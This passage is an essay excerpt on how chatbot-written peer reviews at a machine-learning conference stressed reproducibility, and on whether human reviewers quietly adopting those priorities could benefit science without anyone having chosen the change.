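A change with a suspect history may sometimes improve a standard. Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews from a machine-learning conference where, according to an analysis they cite, chatbots wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. These reviews focused more than human ones on whether others could reproduce a paper's results and apply them on a larger scale. Suppose human reviewers gradually adopted the same priorities from reading such reviews. Many scientists think their field has neglected reproducibility, so the change might well serve the goods of science. But no one would have argued for it or chosen it, and the reviewers might not know why their priorities had changed. Researchers could measure whether published results then held up better. If the results did hold up better, scientists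 would still have to decide whether to keep the new priorities, but they could now give reasons for them.
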